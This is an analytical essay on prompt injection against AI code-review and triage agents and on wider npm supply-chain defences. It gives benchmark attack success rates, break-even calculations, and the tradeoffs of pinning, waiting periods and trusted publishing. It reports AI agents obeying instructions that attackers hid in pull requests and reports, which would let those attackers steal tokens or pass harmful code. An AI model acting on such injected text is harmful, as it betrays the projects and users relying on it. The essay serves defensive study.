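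Contestants could see the conversation leading up to the text they controlled, which real attackers seldom can, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for real attacks of this kind. But in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if it also stayed hidden from the user, so the success rates probably understate how often agents followed the attackers' instructions.

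Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, was also the model behind Cline's bot. When Khan tested a copy of Cline's setup, the model followed his injected instruction every time. The results are compatible because the 0.5 percent is an average over good and bad attempts in many settings. Khan was repeating an attack that worked in one setting, and an attacker needs only one such attack.

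Newer models do better on average, but the results depend heavily on the number of attempts and the setting. The table combines figures from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), VentureBeat, and Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The tests differ, so a lower number in one row doesn't prove that its model is safer.

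| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success within many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, automated attacker | not reported | 34% within 320 |

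Anthropic published the Gray Swan comparison, which ranks its own model first, although an outside company designed the test. The 78.6 percent figure for Opus 4.6 fell to 57.1 percent with safeguards on.

If each attempt independently had a 3.1 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 38 percent of the time (1 − 0.969^15 ≈ 0.38). The measured figure was 20 percent, which suggests that some scenarios are fairly easy to attack and others very hard. A project can't tell from the average which kind its setup resembles.

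Which column matters most depends on the attacker. An attacker targeting one project may be able to practise on a private copy of its setup, where failed attempts alert nobody, so the results for many attempts matter most. An attacker who will accept any victim can try each project once, so the single-attempt results matter most. If 10,000 projects used a reviewer that failed 0.2 percent of the time, one attempt on each would produce about 20 successes.

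Kurakin and colleagues also found that a model's resistance depends on which model is attacking it. They tested this in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73 percent of the scenarios when a copy of itself was the attacker, but in only 34 percent against the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Weaker Gemini models almost never broke Argon within 150 attempts, while Argon broke another copy of itself in 13 percent of the scenarios. So an agent that nobody updates can become less safe as attackers get better models. Three open-weight models resisted in only 1 percent of the scenarios over the full 320 attempts, which matters for volunteers who run such models because the models are cheap.

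Google had turned off the separate defences around its Gemini models for those tests, so its finished products should resist the attacks better. The injected instructions also asked for harmless actions, which there is less reason for a model to refuse than theft. In a smaller test with the defences on, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

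A newer or more capable model does not guarantee better protection either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average across the models tested. The rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5 and 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4, but only 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may sometimes resist an attack because it can't carry out the instruction.

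### Better training or less access?

Optimists can point to quick progress against prompt injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent against Opus 5. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8. If this continues, prompt injection may become too unreliable to be worth the trouble for most attackers, who can also trick people, as happened with the maintainer of axios.

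Some of this progress comes from defences around the model. In Anthropic's tests of the later Fable 5.1, a filter could pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The scores from these tests therefore measure the whole product, and a developer who builds an agent on Fable 5.1 without the filter may get a different result.

The main objection to relying on training is that attackers' models improve too. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions work on recent Gemini models, yet the new automated attacker still succeeded. They conclude that developers should not rely on training alone. Schneier on Security similarly says that prevention is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

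David C would focus mainly on limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model reading someone's text has only that person's privileges. An AI reviewer handling a stranger's pull request could then read the public code and comment on it, as the stranger can, but could not reach any secrets. Even a more skilled attacker would gain nothing by hijacking the reviewer, because it would have no token to steal.

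For the date library, that rule would have almost no downside, since a reviewer doesn't need to publish releases. It would seriously restrict an agent that has to read outsiders' reports and then repair private code. The Record quotes an acknowledgement that this kind of solution would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Some companies will therefore accept more risk to get more work out of their agents, and for them the model's own resistance matters a great deal.

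Resistance to instructions hidden in the text matters even for an AI reviewer with no access to secrets, because limiting its access can't stop it from calling a harmful change safe. To guard against that mistake, a project needs either a model that attackers rarely fool or a person who still reads the change.

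## When does a defensive tool cost more than it protects?

Restricting an AI reviewer's access makes it safer but often less useful. Before deciding how much access to give it, a project has to decide whether the tool is worth having, because there is a serious argument that defensive automation helps attackers more than defenders.

AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, and attackers can learn from every published fix where a flaw was. Attackers who compromise a widely used security tool can reach many of its users at once, as they did with Trivy and could have done with CodeRabbit. Automation also gives maintainers a reason to stop reading changes themselves. On this view, defenders who adopt the same tool share a weak point and lose the human review that might have caught its failure.

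All of these harms are possible, but whether they outweigh the harm from the attacks that the tools prevent depends on how likely and how large each is.

### A break-even test

A defensive tool is worth deploying if the harm it prevents in a year (*H*) exceeds the chance that attackers turn it against its users that year (*p*) multiplied by the harm that would follow (*L*). Equivalently, *p* must be less than *H* / *L*.

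Suppose a tool prevents $6,000 of harm a year but would cause $200,000 of harm, roughly the average clean-up cost in the TeamPCP campaign, if attackers turned it against the company using it. The tool prevents more harm than it can be expected to cause only while the yearly chance of such an attack is below 3 percent. If the company cuts the tool's privileges so that the loss is only $20,000, that limit rises to 30 percent.

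The restricted tool will probably do less good, though. The table shows the average gain or loss per year, assuming the restricted tool prevents 2 units a year instead of 3.

| Yearly chance that attackers turn the tool | Full access | Restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | +2.5 | +1.95 |
| 1.1% | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| 5% | −2 | +1.5 |
| 20% | −17 | 0 |

Full access is the better choice only below about 1.1 percent. A company with evidence to justify that much trust in a tool could reasonably give it more access, but few companies have such evidence.

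### When everyone uses the same tool

The average loss from a security tool doesn't show how losses are distributed across companies and years. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a tool with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a 100-unit loss. If every company has a different tool, about ten of them suffer a loss in a typical year. If they all share one tool that fails for everyone at once, there are no losses in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 companies need help together. The average loss is the same, but the failure of a shared tool is much harder to recover from. Sharing a tool also looks safe for a long time, since the chance of ten years in a row without a failure is about 90 percent.

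Sharing a tool also has advantages, since a popular tool has more people watching it and one fix can protect all its users. Trivy's developers noticed the altered program within about three hours, whereas a scanner with 50 users might stay compromised for months.

Some of the people who bear the losses never chose the tool. If the date library's maintainer would bear only 10 of the 100 units of loss and her users the other 90, she might accept a 30 percent chance of disaster even though the limit for everyone together is 3 percent. She might do this without being selfish, because she may not know who her users are. In one npm campaign in 2026, attackers moved from a few very popular packages to those of other maintainers, typically with stolen publishing tokens. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M weekly downloads* counts 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages.

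Faghani's simulation also produced more damage in networks with hubs or short paths between systems than in randomly connected ones. In his model, a small outbreak dies out only if defenders contain compromised systems faster than those systems compromise others. A security tool that connects to everything is a hub, so it makes that condition harder to meet.

Dependence on a few vendors can also add risk. GitHub hosts code, runs the npm package registry and sells Copilot, which can review code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites an estimate that GitHub's Dependabot accounts for more than 65 percent of dependency management activity on the platform. One mistake at GitHub could therefore affect a company's code, dependencies and reviews at the same time.

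Buying a second AI reviewer from another company helps less than it seems to, because both products may use the same model. Even different models share some mistakes. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* reports that leading models consistently invent the same names for packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful changes, 1 percent get past both when their misses are independent, and 5 percent get past both when half of each reviewer's misses are shared.

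### Compared with what?

The break-even test compares a tool with having no tool, but most projects already have some defense, so a new tool can pass the test and still be a worse choice than the existing one. Suppose an older scanner prevents 2 units of harm a year and has a 1 percent annual chance of causing a loss of 100 units, for an average net gain of 1 unit a year. An AI tool that prevents 3 units but has a 2.5 percent chance of causing the same loss has an average net gain of only 0.5.

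Many companies will add the AI tool and keep the scanner, as OpenAI advises its customers to do. They then run the risks of both, so the AI tool is worth adding only if the benefit of catching what the scanner would miss outweighs the risk it adds. If that benefit is only 1 unit a year, the added risk has to be below 1 percent a year.

The other alternative to an AI reviewer is a human one, who is often tired. Attackers deceived the maintainers of XZ Utils and axios without compromising any security tool. Techzine reports that maintainers compare the flood of AI-written bug reports and pull requests to a denial-of-service attack, and that exhausted volunteers might accept a malicious change. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, says his team has seen fake accounts endorsing problematic patches on other projects since the XZ Utils attack. An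 AI reviewer should therefore be compared with the attention maintainers can give now, which may be much less than a few years ago.

Sometimes the best alternative is to drop the task. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests reducing or eliminating low-value processes, since this may carry less risk than giving them to an AI agent. For example, Cline used a bot to sort bug reports, but a form with a few fixed categories might have done much of that job, and nobody could have hijacked the form with a cleverly worded report.

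### Why public incidents can't settle the sum

Because prevented attacks seldom leave a record, a list of public incidents contains many of the worst losses and almost none of the gains. Vendors publish some of their successes, which introduces a different bias. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes how the security company Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing a package with a publishing weakness that left it open to hijacking. We know about this because Bloom announced it. Adebayo does not report that anyone had hijacked the package, so the block may not have prevented an attack.

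A clean record is also weak evidence that a tool is safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of an incident is below 3 percent, we would need about 100 years of use without one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Twenty unrelated tools could provide that in five years. A single tool with 10,000 customers accumulates more than 100 years of use in a week, but those years don't count as independent evidence because the failure that matters most would hit all the customers together.

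Registries could provide better evidence by publishing how many releases they block and how many of those blocks turn out to be wrong. A large company could also use an AI reviewer on a randomly chosen half of its projects and compare the two halves, although serious attacks may be too rare for the difference to show.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Withholding credentials from an agent that reads untrusted text reduces the loss *L* in the break-even test, but the agent then can't do jobs that need those credentials. In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C suggests that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

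This safeguard fails if the agent can influence something more powerful than itself, as Cline's bot could. In June 2026, GitHub closed a common route for such influence by restricting less trusted jobs' ability to change stored files that other jobs reuse.

Staged publishing also keeps the pipeline from publishing on its own, because a maintainer must approve each release. Since September, GitHub has let maintainers approve a staged package only after npm has finished scanning it for malware. But nobody can publish while the maintainer is asleep or on holiday.

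Separating the roles also doesn't help much when attackers take over the account of someone with authority over both. On June 1, 2026, attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm inside. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, every trust control along the way accepted the packages.

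### Exact versions and waiting periods

A project can also protect itself by accepting new code more slowly, for example by fixing, or "pinning", the exact version of each dependency so that a poisoned update doesn't arrive automatically. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of changes in the dependencies of npm packages and GitHub projects. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable components. In projects with at least 498 dependencies, it also increased exposure to malicious updates.

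This strange result comes from the way npm chooses versions. A project can pin only the dependencies it selects itself, and those bring in others that may still update freely. When it can, npm shares one copy of a component among all the packages that need it. Exact versions make sharing harder, so npm probably installs more copies, each with its own dependencies. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the study were large enough for this to matter.

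An application such as the payroll product can record the version of every dependency in a lock file, which protects it until someone regenerates the file. The date library can't pass such a file on to its users. Hao He and colleagues found that coordinated pinning in 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of malicious updates by nearly 30 percent, or by up to 75 percent if npm let packages pass on their pinned versions. Pinning a version by name also doesn't guarantee that the code stays the same, since the Trivy attackers linked existing version names to new code.

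Better evidence supports waiting before installing a new release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who promoted waiting in late 2025, found that eight of ten attacks he examined had attack windows of under a week.

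Waiting before installing a new release mostly stops attacks that someone notices quickly. The XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for at least a month, so a week's wait would not have stopped it, and attackers may learn to make their code less conspicuous at first. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches, although Dependabot exempts security fixes. pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, now waits a day by default, but it will still install a newer release if it finds no older version that meets the requirements.

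*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that people who wait are relying on others to install the release first and get hacked. This is less of a problem when scanners find the malware, as happened with TanStack and Cline, because scanners keep working however long everyone else waits. The essay proposes that registries hold every release for a few days, much as the Linux project Debian holds new packages for two to ten days before they reach its "testing" version. That would protect people who never change a setting. But urgent fixes would need a faster route, which attackers would try to use.

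### Short-lived credentials and the npm flaw

In October 2026, Bloom disclosed a serious flaw in trusted publishing, npm's system of short-lived credentials. npm identified a project's repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer had renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could take the old name and publish to the maintainer's package. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that the attack worked only if the project had never published from the named repository.

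Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the exposed packages had more than a million combined downloads a month. That is only several hundred each on average, and npm has more than three million packages, so the flaw affected a small part of the registry. But the maintainers had adopted the safeguard GitHub recommended, and an attacker would not have needed to steal anything from them.

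Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until October 2. Now a new configuration expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes successfully, which ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. This adds little work for maintainers, who have to repeat the setup only if they do it too early. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw during those four months or before.

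Short-lived credentials also can't stop someone who controls the pipeline. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September. The 119 are only about 3 percent of the malicious versions in Santos-Grueiro's count, which is encouraging, but most of the attacked packages had never used trusted publishing or signed build records, so attackers had easier ways in.

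These records let users reject any release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one, and pnpm offers this rule as an option. Santos-Grueiro found that it stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of the failures came from a single release of the semver component, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. To keep their software working, 994 public projects have exempted that release. The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but in 15 of those cases the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and avoid being flagged.

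### How many projects use these safeguards

Adoption is uneven, and the figures depend heavily on which projects researchers count. The table combines results from Tanaka and colleagues, Santos-Grueiro, PyPI (2025) and *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026).

| Safeguard | Where | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period in Dependabot | 1,462 popular GitHub projects, April 2026 | 9% of projects |
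| Trusted publishing | PyPI, 2025 | more than 20% of uploaded files |
| Signed build records | Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51% of packages |
| Signed build records | Random npm packages with regular releases | 26% of packages |
| Signed build records | All packages on four registries | 2.0 to 6.6% of packages |

The 9 percent is 135 projects that had adopted a waiting period within ten months of GitHub introducing the option. None had dropped it entirely, and security was a reason for 83 of the 92 whose motives Tanaka and colleagues could identify. Many had adopted it in response to a warning from an automated checker. Maintainers therefore seem content with waiting periods once something prompts them to start. When GitHub made a wait the default in July, the change probably reached far more projects in a day than the option had in a year. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens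 npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), many of GitHub's recent changes alter defaults in this way.

Some new security defaults will break legitimate software. Version 12 of npm's installer, by default, turns off the scripts that packages run during installation. Attackers use these scripts to steal credentials immediately, but several popular packages rely on them for legitimate reasons, so users of those packages have to approve the scripts one by one.

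### Asking a person first

The May 2026 guidance from six agencies recommends that people approve an AI agent's high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. It also recommends isolation, continuous monitoring, gradual deployment and strict limits on privileges. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, lists gaps in accountability among the risks, and a named approver would help close them.

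Human approval works best for rare decisions. The date library's maintainer might publish once a month and could easily spend ten minutes checking each release. But Bloom estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's computer, not counting the dependencies those packages bring in. At two minutes each, approving them would take nearly 12 hours a month, and most developers would soon be clicking "yes" without reading. To control those installations, a company would do better to use an automatic rule, such as a waiting period, and reserve human approval for releases and credentials.
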